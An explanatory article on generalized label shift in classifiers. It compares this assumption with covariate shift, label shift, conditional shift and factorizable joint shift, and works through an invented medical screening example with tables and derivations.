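# Generalized label shift: when inputs and label proportions both change

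## What can change between training data and later data?

Dataset shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data used to train a statistical model and that of the data the model is later applied to. It is a persistent problem for classifiers, programs that assign each input (a chest X-ray, an e-mail, a row of blood values) to one of a fixed set of classes. Textbook guarantees for classifiers assume that the two distributions are the same. In practice, hospitals buy new scanners, diseases come and go with the seasons, and a classifier that did well in testing starts to make more mistakes. Generalized label shift is a fairly recent assumption about how such changes happen, and it concerns a summary of the input rather than the raw input. It relaxes older, simpler assumptions, which readers need to know to understand it.

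In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) use heart disease to illustrate the problem. They fit a linear classifier to the age and cholesterol of patients at a hospital in Budapest and apply it to patients in Long Beach, California. The California patients differ in age, and the line that separated the sick from the healthy in Budapest works poorly for them.

### Source, target and the missing labels

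X is the input and Y is its label, the class it truly belongs to. A joint distribution gives the probability of every pair (x, y). The labelled training data come from the source, which has joint distribution P with probabilities p(x, y). The classifier has to perform on the target, which has joint distribution Q with probabilities q(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommended the name "dataset shift" for every case in which P and Q differ. Researchers had previously called much the same thing "concept drift", "changing environments" or "fracture points".

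Target labels are scarcer than target inputs. A hospital that wants to use a classifier trained elsewhere can usually collect its own scans immediately, but confirming diagnoses takes experts and time. In the usual setting, called unsupervised domain adaptation, the analyst therefore has labelled examples from the source but only inputs from the target. With enough data, the analyst knows the source distribution p(x, y) and q(x), the frequency of each input in the target. The analyst still doesn't know q(y), the target's label proportions, or q(y | x), the probability of each target label given the input, which the classifier needs.

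Unlabelled target inputs alone cannot determine q(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme case in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same, but every cat is now labelled a dog and every dog a cat. Someone who sees only the unlabelled pictures cannot tell this from no change at all. More generally, multiplying q(x) by any conditional distribution r(y | x) gives a joint distribution consistent with every target input anyone could collect. Tasche (2023) therefore calls estimating target label proportions an ill-posed problem, unless the analyst restricts which joint distributions are possible.

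An analyst has to assume something about how the two domains are related, and that assumption may be false. Kouw and Loog conclude that every adaptive classifier fails in some setting. Many approaches also need overlap, since a source with no pictures of foxes doesn't help a classifier recognize them. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, assumes that whatever has zero probability in the source also has zero probability in the target, and concedes that this is rather strong.

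### Two ways to take the joint distribution apart

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). The first corresponds to drawing an input and then a label for it, and the second to drawing a label and then an input from that class. Dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / p(x), which gives the probability of each class for an input based on how common the class is and how its inputs are distributed. The familiar kinds of shift differ in which of these factors change.

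Under covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable), p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The heart patients would be an example if a person of a given age and cholesterol level had the same risk in Long Beach as in Budapest, and only the mix of patients differed.

In label shift, also called target shift or prior probability shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. If the cause is an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. Because the disease is more common, a cough that was weak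 evidence of pneumonia in August may be good evidence during the outbreak.

Conditional shift is a change in p(x | y). For example, a new scanner that gives every image more contrast changes how both sick and healthy lungs look. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* uses the term in this sense. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it only when the label proportions stay fixed, and calls a change in both "generalized target shift". Conditional shift can also have a subtler source. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that, strictly speaking, hospitals differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes. If pneumonia is mostly viral at one hospital and mostly bacterial at another, and the two types look different on a scan, then scans labeled "pneumonia" will look different at each hospital.

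In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes because the meaning of the labels changes. For example, the words Americans use for soft drinks vary by region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over time, so a patient with the same symptoms may get a different diagnosis in ten years than they would today.

These categories overlap. Label shift usually changes p(y | x) too, as the cough example shows. A pure concept shift nearly always changes p(x | y), and Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify a changed p(x | y) with constant label proportions as concept shift. When the input determines the label, covariate shift and label shift can occur together.

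*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that simplifying the input, by dropping variables or by any other mapping, preserves label shift but can break covariate shift. Suppose heart disease depends on both age and cholesterol, covariate shift holds for the pair, and the target's patients are older. Without age in the input, a given cholesterol level goes with a higher risk in the target than in the source. If label shift holds instead, sick patients have the same distribution of age and cholesterol in both places, and so do healthy patients. Each group then also has the same distribution of cholesterol alone, so label shift still holds without age.

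Covariate shift also isn't enough to guarantee that learning will succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with finely spaced points along a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and all have label 1. No point has two different labels, so covariate shift holds, and any interval of the line contains nearly the same share of source points as of target points. Yet the best cut-off rule for the source is wrong on almost the whole target. Real labels seldom alternate like this, but the example rules out a general guarantee. Giving every point a tiny probability in both domains, so that they overlap, does not restore the guarantee.

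### Cause and effect as a guide

The direction of causation can give an analyst a reason to assume that one factor will stay the same. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) consider a single cause and a single effect with no hidden common cause. They assume that the mechanism turning cause into effect is independent of the distribution of the cause. If either the mechanism or the distribution changes, there is then no reason to expect the other to change with it.

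Suppose first that the input causes the label. One example is predicting splicing patterns (how a cell cuts and joins its genetic transcripts) from genomic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may well be the same in all of them, so p(y | x) carries over and covariate shift is the natural assumption. In handwritten digit recognition, the label causes the input. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand, which produces the image. The mechanism is p(x | y), and a change in how often people write each digit produces label shift.

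This argument rests on plausibility, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that they prove no theorems. It implies that if the input is the cause, its distribution contains no information about p(y | x), so collecting more unlabelled target inputs does not help to estimate p(y | x). *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion through an information-theoretic analysis, and finds that unlabelled target inputs help under certain conditions when the label is the cause.

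Deciding whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input can take some care. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, propose asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would not have changed, so the disease is the cause and the image is the effect. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" from looking at the same image might have changed, so in that case the image is the cause. The two tasks are therefore likely to face different kinds of shift, even though they use the same images. Labels extracted from radiology reports are harder to classify this way, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

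An analyst who knows the correct causal direction can tell which factor of the joint distribution should stay the same when the distribution of causes changes. But the mechanism linking cause to effect can also change. For example, a new scanner changes how a disease appears in an image.

### When both factors change

Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed this double change among the remaining types of shift but set it aside as rarer than the others and, for the time being, "impossible to solve". Its rarity is doubtful, at least in medicine. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from a third collection, iCAD. Patients were younger at Emory than at Duke, and older in iCAD. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*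 (2025) uses two large public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which differ in scanners, disease prevalence and patient population.

*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) describes conditional shift as ill-posed in general, because source data and target inputs do not determine the target's p(x | y) without further constraints. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in image characteristics can alter a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. If the images changed instead of the prevalence, correcting for label proportions may badly damage the predicted probabilities.

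### A screening example

In an invented screening programme, each patient is sick (Y = 1) or healthy (Y = 0). The input has two parts. S is 1 if a certain sign appears on the scan and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 or 0 depending on which of two scanner types the clinic used. The sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy patients, in both the source and the target and on either scanner type. In the source, 50% of patients are sick, and 20% of each group, sick and healthy, have B = 1. In the target, 10% of patients are sick, and 70% of each group have B = 1.

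| Input | p(x) | q(x) | Chance of sickness, source | Chance of sickness, target | Share of the sick, source | Share of the sick, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, B = 1 | 10% | 18.2% | 80% | 30.8% | 16% | 56% |
| S = 1, B = 0 | 40% | 7.8% | 80% | 30.8% | 64% | 24% |
| S = 0, B = 1 | 10% | 51.8% | 20% | 2.7% | 4% | 14% |
| S = 0, B = 0 | 40% | 22.2% | 20% | 2.7% | 16% | 6% |

Neither covariate shift nor label shift holds in this example. Covariate shift requires the chance of sickness for each input to be the same in both domains, but for a patient with the sign, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80% in the source and 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31% in the target. Label shift requires the sick to have the same mix of inputs in both domains, but the combination S = 1, B = 1 accounts for 16% of the sick in the source and 56% in the target.

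Either change alone would have fit a standard assumption. If the scanner mix alone had changed, the chance of sickness for each input would have stayed the same, so covariate shift would have held. Conditional shift would have held too, because the inputs within each class would have changed. If the rate of sickness alone had changed, label shift would have held.

An analyst who wrongly assumes covariate shift here cannot detect the mistake from the unlabelled data. The sign appears in 26% of target patients, so applying the source's probabilities gives an estimated sickness rate of 0.26 × 80% + 0.74 × 20% = 35.6%. The true rate is 10%, but both rates are consistent with the same target inputs. The analyst can, however, use the unlabelled data to rule out label shift for the full input (S, B). In the source, 20% of patients in each class are on scanner type B = 1, so any mixture of the classes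 would also have 20%, but the target clinic observes 70%.

The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label given the features, and no other rule using those features has a lower error. In this example's source data, it predicts that a patient is sick whenever the sign is present, and it is wrong 20% of the time. In the target data, patients with the sign are less than 50% likely to be sick, so this rule is no longer the best.

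Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Between source and target, it is 0.4 for the label proportions and 0.5 for the inputs, where the largest difference is in the probability of scanner type B = 1. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the sum of the absolute differences in label proportions, which is twice the total variation distance, or 0.8.

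The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with a mixture of both. In its standard form, the mixture weights them equally, and the divergence is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences from each distribution to that mixture. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from one distribution to another is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the first's probabilities to the second's, with the expectation taken under the first. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) defines a version with adjustable weights, which matches the standard one when the weights are equal. With base-2 logarithms, the standard divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is about 0.15 for the two sets of label proportions.

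Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the source, the sign S carries about 0.28 bits of information about sickness. The scanner type B carries none in either domain, so all the useful information in the input is in S. The distribution of S within each class is the same in source and target. Generalized label shift assumes that some representation of the input has this property.

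## What does generalized label shift assume?

A representation Z = g(X) is what a mapping g keeps of the input X. It can be a single column of a spreadsheet, or the few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who introduced the term generalized label shift (GLS), define it as a condition on such a representation. Z satisfies GLS if, for every label y and every value z,

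p(z | y) = q(z | y)

Each class then has the same distribution of Z in the source and the target. The condition does not involve the label proportions p(y) and q(y), so they may differ by any amount.

In the screening example, S (the sign on the scan) satisfies GLS because it appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both domains. Neither the scanner type B nor the full input (S, B) satisfies GLS.

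The overall distribution of Z can still change under GLS. Half of the source patients have the sign but only 26% of the target patients do, because fewer of them are sick. But a rule based on Z has the same error rate within each class in both populations. If a clinic diagnoses everyone with the sign as sick, it will miss 20% of the sick and wrongly diagnose 20% of the healthy, whether its patients come from the source or the target.

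GLS allows any change in the information that g discards, so it applies much more widely than ordinary label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues mention classifiers trained on computer-generated images and used on real ones. The two sets of images do not overlap, so label shift is false for the raw input, but some representation may still satisfy GLS. Their other example is MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. The contour of a 7 may look roughly the same in both, even if the images do not. They add that source and target can each have their own mapping (here, a separate contour extractor), provided the outputs match within each class.

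### From the whole input to a constant

If g is the identity, Z is the input itself and GLS is ordinary label shift. As with label shift, if Z satisfies GLS, so does any function of Z. The simplest summary, a constant g(x) = c, has the same distribution in every class of every domain, so it satisfies GLS for any source and target.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues list this among the attractions of GLS, which is "always achievable". It is also an objection. If some representation satisfies GLS for every pair of distributions, then the bare claim that one exists says nothing about any particular pair. In the screening example, a constant gives every target patient the same 10% chance of sickness, while S separates a group at 31% from a group at 2.7%. (The most probable label is "healthy" for everyone in either case, so counting errors would not reveal the difference. It would matter a great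 deal to a clinic deciding whom to re-examine.)

The assumption must also say that an informative representation satisfies GLS, and this can be false. Suppose that the sign is the only input, that patients with it have an 80% chance of being sick and patients without it a 20% chance in both domains, and that its frequency rises from 50% to 80%. This is covariate shift. The share of sick patients who have the sign rises from 80% to 0.64 / 0.68 = 94%, so the sign does not satisfy GLS. The only other mappings of a yes-or-no input are a constant, which is uninformative, and the sign with its two values swapped, which fails for the same reason. GLS therefore relaxes label shift, but when labels are noisy it does not cover every covariate shift.

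*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) sets a minimum for how informative Z must be. It calls a transformation trivial if the distributions of its output in the different classes are linearly dependent. With two classes, this means that the distributions are identical, so the output cannot distinguish the classes. With three classes, a trivial transformation can still separate some of them. Suppose a feature is always 0 in class A, always 1 in class B, and 0 or 1 with equal chance in class C. It separates A from B perfectly, but a target consisting only of C would show the same mix of 0s and 1s as a target that is half A and half B, so the feature does not determine the label proportions.

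Gong and colleagues also want Z to be sufficient, which means that it predicts the label as well as the full input X does. This holds exactly when the label is independent of X given Z. Their method penalizes lost information about the label, which it measures on the source data, where there are labels.

But sufficiency in the source can conflict with GLS. Suppose the source clinics had sent suspicious cases to the new scanner, so that B = 1 for 40% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, while the target clinics assign scanners at random. B would then help predict sickness in the source, so S alone would not be sufficient there. B would still be useless in the target, so S would be the right representation. Gong and colleagues concede that in practice too few components may be both stable and predictive.

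In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat constant representations as a trivial case and assume that useful ones also exist. They judge usefulness by comparing the target error of two classifiers. The first is the best classifier that uses only a representation whose distribution within each class is the same in the source and target, and the second is the best classifier that can use the whole input.

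### When the input determines the label

If labels contain no noise and one function h\* gives the correct label for every input in both domains, so that Y = h\*(X), then h\* is itself a representation that satisfies GLS, because its value is y for every input of class y in both domains. It also classifies perfectly, so no representation is more informative about the label. Tachet des Combes and colleagues regard the fact that GLS allows h\* as perhaps its most important property. Marginal alignment, which makes the overall distribution of Z the same in both domains, rules out h\* whenever the label proportions differ, because the overall distribution of h\*(X) is the label proportions.

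This establishes whether a good representation exists, but it doesn't help the analyst find one, because h\* is what the analyst is trying to learn. In the example of finely spaced points from Ben-David and colleagues, suppose every point has at least a tiny probability in both domains. Whether a point is odd or even then satisfies GLS and determines the label, but an analyst whose source consists almost entirely of odd points has very little data to learn this from.

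The screening example has no such function, because sick and healthy patients can have identical inputs.

### Why unlabelled data cannot confirm it

GLS is an assumption about q(z | y), so checking it directly requires target labels. Unlabelled target data can sometimes refute it. If S satisfies GLS, the frequency of the sign in the target must lie between 20% (nobody is sick) and 80% (everybody is sick). A frequency of 90% would prove that something other than the label proportions had changed.

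The observed 26% passes this test and fits a sickness rate of 10%, but it fits other explanations equally well. If 20% of target patients were sick, and the sign appeared in only 50% of them and still in 20% of the healthy, its frequency would also be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%. GLS would then be false for S, and an analyst who assumed it held would put the sickness rate at half its true value. The unlabelled records of the sign can't distinguish the two cases, so the analyst needs an outside reason to believe that sick patients show the sign as often as before.

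An analyst who has several labelled sources, as Wu and colleagues do, can check whether a representation is stable within each class from one source to the next. If it is stable across hospitals that differ a lot, it will probably be stable at a new hospital too, though this remains an extrapolation.

### Where the idea and its names came from

Before the term "generalized label shift" existed, *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) studied "generalized target shift", in which both p(y) and p(x | y) change. It allowed p(x | y) to change only within certain constraints, and it reweighted or transformed the source data to match the target's inputs. According to *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026), the 2013 paper also assumed that p(y) and p(x | y) change independently.

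The method assumed that shifting and stretching each class's feature values would turn the source distribution into the target's. This would hold, for example, if a scanner made every image brighter by the same amount. Gong and colleagues considered the assumption restrictive because many features are very noisy or do not match even after this adjustment, so they looked for the parts of the input that do match. Their "conditional invariant components" are linear combinations of the features whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains, which is the GLS condition for a linear g. Their "conditional transferable components" are a looser version whose within-class distributions match after shifting and stretching.

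Gong and colleagues wrote the central equation four years before it became known as GLS. The 2020 paper extended it to mappings of any form, including neural networks, and added theorems about the resulting error. The 2020 paper cites both earlier papers in a list of works that developed the causal perspective of Schölkopf and colleagues. Luo and Ren credit Tachet des Combes and colleagues with the first formal definition of GLS, which is fair for the name and the general form.

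The older name, "generalized target shift", is still in use and is easy to confuse with "generalized label shift" (GLS). *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) uses the older name in its 2013 sense. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) applies it to the representation Z, to mean that the label proportions differ and that the distribution of Z also differs for at least one class. The analyst has to repair this second mismatch, which GLS assumes is absent.

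"Conditionally invariant components", the term that Wu and colleagues use, does refer to the GLS condition, extended to any number of sources.

The term "generalized label shift" has a second, unrelated meaning. *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference* (Masserano, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers trained on scientific simulations, for example of cosmic rays striking the atmosphere. The simulated data depend on the label and on nuisance parameters, which are quantities such as a calibration error that affect the measurements but are of no interest in themselves. The nuisance parameters are known during training but not afterwards. In this paper, GLS means that the distributions of the label and the nuisance parameters both change, while the distribution of X given both stays the same.

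A variant of the screening example satisfies this condition but not the one from 2020. Suppose the sign shows up in 90% of sick patients on the new scanner and 75% on the old one, at every clinic. Given the patient's health and the scanner, the sign is equally common in source and target. But as the new scanner's share rises from 20% to 70%, the share of sick patients with the sign rises from 78% to 85.5%, so S no longer satisfies p(z | y) = q(z | y). Masserano and colleagues use a classifier that returns a set of possible labels, rather than looking for a stable representation. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability, whatever the class and the nuisance parameters are. This guarantee can make the sets larger and less informative.

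### How the four assumptions compare

| Type of shift | What stays fixed | What may change | What the analyst must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(y \| x) | p(x), and through it the label proportions | The ratio q(x)/p(x) for each input, if correcting by weights |
| Label shift | p(x \| y) | p(y) | The class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) |
| Conditional shift | Nothing in general; p(y) in the narrow sense of 2013 | p(x \| y) | A transformation or representation that undoes the change |
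| Generalized label shift | p(z \| y) for an informative Z = g(X) | p(y), and whatever g discards from X | The mapping g and the class weights |

The items in the last column differ greatly in difficulty. A ten-class problem needs only ten class weights, whereas the ratio q(x)/p(x) is a function over all possible inputs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues similarly describe earlier methods that weight examples by their features as statistically inefficient and computationally demanding. GLS uses one weight per class, but the analyst also has to find g, usually by training a neural network without any target labels.

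The condition also makes sense when labels are numbers rather than classes. Tasche analyses this case along with factorizable joint shift, a different assumption about how inputs and labels change together.

### What the reviewers asked

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the 2020 paper by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, released the paper's four reviews, a summary of them and a response to the reviewers. According to the summary, the paper's theoretical foundation is solid and every reviewer found the GLS framework interesting. The main concern in the summary was the experiments.

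One reviewer doubted that GLS could hold in real applications. Tachet des Combes and colleagues agreed that it is hard to satisfy exactly, but replied that two of their main theorems, which guided the design of their algorithms, do not need it to hold exactly. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how far real data depart from GLS, which may also be impossible to measure from unlabelled target data.

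Another reviewer of the paper by Tachet des Combes and colleagues asked whether GLS was an assumption or a condition they aimed to achieve. The response does not address this, but the published abstract calls GLS "a new assumption", a phrase missing from the sentence the reviewer had quoted. Some ambiguity remains, because the same abstract gives conditions for GLS to hold and the paper discusses algorithms that try to enforce it. Both readings are useful. One can assume that an informative representation satisfying GLS exists for the two domains, and then aim to train a network to find it, which can fail even when the assumption is true.

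The reviewer who doubted that GLS was realistic also raised label switching, in which a learned representation maps one class of the target to where a different class of the source belongs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues answered that this was a separate problem from theirs. That answer is less convincing, because a representation that puts sick target patients among healthy source patients violates GLS by definition, so any method that aims for GLS has to prevent such switches. Wu and colleagues later wrote that it was not known how to identify stable components reliably with the algorithms from the 2020 paper.

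## How does it combine changed inputs with changed label proportions?

Under generalized label shift, the label proportions and the inputs can both change, and the density ratio q(x, y) / p(x, y) reflects both changes. It measures how common a combination of input and label is in the target relative to the source. In the screening example, sick patients who have the sign and were scanned on the new scanner (B = 1) make up 8% of the source and 5.6% of the target, so their density ratio is 0.7. That is the product of 0.2, because the share of patients who are sick fell from 50% to 10%, and 3.5, because the new scanner's share rose from 20% to 70%.

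Every other combination works the same way. The class weights are 0.2 for the sick and 1.8 for the healthy, and the scanner factors are 3.5 for B = 1 and 0.375 for B = 0.

| Density ratio | B = 1 (factor 3.5) | B = 0 (factor 0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick (factor 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.075 |
| Healthy (factor 1.8) | 6.3 | 0.675 |

The sign S does not affect the ratio, because its frequency among the sick is the same in the source and the target, and so is its frequency among the healthy.

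### Shifts that factorize

He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, gave this pattern its name. A shift is a factorizable joint shift if

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) v(y)

where u depends only on the input and v only on the label. Only the product matters, since doubling u and halving v changes nothing.

Covariate shift and label shift are the two special cases in which one factor equals 1. Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both domains, so v(y) = 1 and the density ratio is q(x) / p(x). Under label shift, p(x | y) is the same in both domains, so u(x) = 1 and the ratio is the class weight w(y). Conversely, a density ratio that depends only on the input implies covariate shift, and one that depends only on the label implies label shift.

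With two classes, factorization means that the odds of sickness change by the same factor, v(1) / v(0), for every input, because dividing the density ratio for the sick by the ratio for the healthy cancels u(x). In the screening example, the factor is 0.2 / 1.8, or one ninth. The odds fall from 4:1 to 4:9 for patients with the sign, and from 1:4 to 1:36 for patients without it.

Such shifts can arise when two kinds of selection act together. In an example from He and colleagues, the task is to predict people's health from their wealth, with a hospital's patients as the source and the whole of society as the target. Unhealthy people and rich people are both overrepresented among the patients. The density ratio factorizes if being rich multiplies a person's chance of appearing in the hospital's data by the same factor whether or not that person is healthy. It would not factorize if wealth affected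 this chance only for healthy people, say because rich people come in for check-ups and everyone comes in when ill.

He et al. describe the biases in the inputs and the labels as statistically independent. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, objects that the property has little to do with statistical independence and compares it to the separation of variables used to solve differential equations. Tasche suggests the name "scaled density ratios", because the ratio of an input's frequency in one class to its frequency in another changes between domains only by a constant factor. In the screening example this factor is 1, so an input with the sign is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy in both domains, although the new scanner has changed how common each input is within both groups.

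### One shift after the other

Every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. Tasche (2026) credits this observation to Dong, Jiang and Yang (2025) and extends it from classes to labels of any kind, including numbers. The result makes factorizable joint shift more plausible as more than a mathematical convenience.

The proof gets from source to target in two steps, through an intermediate distribution. The first step multiplies p(x, y) by v(y) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This changes the label proportions but not the distribution of inputs within each class, so it is a label shift. The second step multiplies the result by u(x) and rescales again, which gives the target. Because u(x) doesn't depend on the label, this step leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged, so it is a covariate shift. The covariate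 shift can also come first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

In the screening example, the label shift produces a population in which 10% of patients are sick and 20% are examined with the new scanner. The chance of sickness is now 30.8% for patients with the sign and 2.7% for those without. The covariate shift then raises the new scanner's share to 70% without changing those chances. A real population need not have passed through the intermediate stage. Clinics could have bought the scanners while the disease was receding, with the same result.

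The factor v(y) can differ from the class weight w(y), because the covariate shift can also change the label proportions. In the earlier example of pure covariate shift, where the sign is the only input and its frequency rises from 50% to 80%, v(y) = 1 for both classes, but the sickness rate rises from 50% to 68%. In the screening example, v(y) and w(y) are equal because the scanner type carries no information about sickness, and changing the scanner mix leaves the sickness rate at 10%.

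### Why the correction works on the original input

Generalized label shift leads to a factorizable joint shift if the representation is also sufficient in both domains, so that p(y | x) = p(y | z) and q(y | x) = q(y | z), where z = g(x). The derivation begins by splitting each joint probability into the probability of the input and the probability of the label given the input:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(x) / p(x)] × [q(y | x) / p(y | x)] = [q(x) / p(x)] × [q(y | z) / p(y | z)]

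By Bayes' rule, q(y | z) = q(y) q(z | y) / q(z), and p(y | z) has the same form. GLS makes q(z | y) and p(z | y) equal, so they cancel, which leaves

q(y | z) / p(y | z) = w(y) p(z) / q(z)

Substituting this into the line above gives

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = w(y) × [q(x) / q(z)] / [p(x) / p(z)] = w(y) × q(x | z) / p(x | z)

The density ratio is therefore the class weight times a function of the input alone. That function is the input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source, among inputs with the same representation. In the screening example, the ratios of scanner shares among patients with the same value of S are 3.5 and 0.375.

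The target's probability for each label now follows. Dividing q(x, y) = w(y) u(x) p(x, y) by q(x) gives q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) × u(x) p(x) / q(x). Everything after the multiplication sign is the same for every label, so q(y | x) is proportional to w(y) p(y | x). Because the probabilities must sum to 1,

q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all labels y′. For a patient with the sign, the products are 0.2 × 80% = 16% for sick and 1.8 × 20% = 36% for healthy, and 16 / (16 + 36) = 30.8%, which is the true target probability.

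This is the formula for ordinary label shift, and it does not contain Z. An analyst who knows p(y | x) and the class weights can correct a classifier that uses the full input without finding the representation. The other factor doesn't require Z either. In Corollary 4.2, Tasche writes it as q(x) / p(x) divided by Σ w(y) p(y | x). For patients with the sign on the new scanner, that is 1.82 / 0.52 = 3.5.

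When the label proportions don't change, every class weight is 1 and the formula gives q(y | x) = p(y | x). GLS with a sufficient representation then reduces to covariate shift, and the predicted probabilities need no correction.

Tasche concludes that it might make sense to stop searching for a representation and estimate the class weights directly with the expectation-maximization algorithm. He argues that representation learning tries to avoid losing predictive power anyway, so sufficiency is likely to hold at least approximately. The suggestion is attractive for clinics with similar patients and equipment, but it requires the source to cover every input that occurs in the target. When a classifier trains on computer-generated images and then has to label photographs, the source provides no value of p(y | x) for a photograph, and the only link between the domains is a representation shared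 by both kinds of image. It is also impossible to check sufficiency in the target without target labels.

### When the scanner depends on the label

Suppose again that the source clinics sent suspicious cases to the new scanner, which this time scanned 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The target clinics assign scanners at random, so each type scans half of the sick and half of the healthy. On either scanner, the sign still appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The share of patients who are sick still falls from 50% at the source clinics to 10% at the target clinics.

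GLS still holds for S, but S is not sufficient in the source, and the density ratio no longer factorizes:

| Density ratio | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.11 | 1 |
| Healthy | 9 | 1 |

In a factorizable shift, the ratio for the sick divided by the ratio for the healthy would be the same in both columns. Here that quotient is 1/81 for the new scanner and 1 for the old one, so no choice of u and v can produce the table.

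Applying the class weights to the full input now gives wrong answers:

| Input | Chance of sickness, source | After applying class weights | True chance, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, B = 1 | 97.3% | 80% | 30.8% |
| S = 1, B = 0 | 30.8% | 4.7% | 30.8% |
| S = 0, B = 1 | 69.2% | 20% | 2.7% |
| S = 0, B = 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

For patients on the new scanner, the weights move the probabilities in the right direction but not nearly far enough. For patients on the old scanner, the source probabilities were already right, and the weights make them wrong. Better estimation would not help, because these are the true weights. An analyst who drops the scanner type and applies the same weights to S alone gets 30.8% and 2.7%, which are correct for all patients, so in this case the analyst does have to find the representation.

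He et al. present GLS as a special case of factorizable joint shift. This is correct under their definition of GLS because that definition requires a sufficient representation. The original 2020 definition does not require one, a difference Tasche pointed out in 2022. The scanner example satisfies the original definition but not the narrower one.

Factorizable joint shift also covers cases that GLS with a sufficient representation does not. In the example of wealth and health, each level of wealth has a different distribution of health, so a sufficient representation has to keep all levels apart and therefore carries the same information as wealth itself. GLS would then require people of a given health to have the same distribution of wealth in the hospital as in society, which they don't. If the input determines the label, He and colleagues prove, factorizable joint shift implies GLS. They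 consider GLS a fairly safe assumption for recognizing digits or objects, but doubtful for tasks such as guessing a person's age from a photograph.

### Why factorization does not settle the target

An analyst cannot determine the target's label proportions just from knowing that the shift factorizes. For any positive values of v(y), the analyst can multiply the source's p(y | x) by v(y), rescale so that the probabilities for each input sum to 1, and multiply the result by the observed target input distribution q(x). The resulting joint distribution has the same input distribution as the target, and its density ratio factorizes.

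In the original screening example, setting v(1) / v(0) to one ninth gives the true sickness rate of 10%. A ratio of 1 gives covariate shift and a rate of 35.6%, and a ratio of 9 gives 76.5%. Tasche's 2022 paper proves the general result for two classes, when the input is informative about the label but never determines it with certainty. For every sickness rate strictly between 0% and 100%, exactly one factorizable joint shift fits the target inputs.

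GLS with a sufficient representation narrows this down by requiring v(y) to equal the class weight w(y). After correction with the class weights for a proposed sickness rate, the target patients' average chance of sickness must then equal that rate. A rate of 35.6% fails because its class weights, about 0.71 and 1.29, give an average of 26.9%, and only a rate of 10% passes. The restriction comes from the assumption, not from the data, which fit covariate shift just as well.

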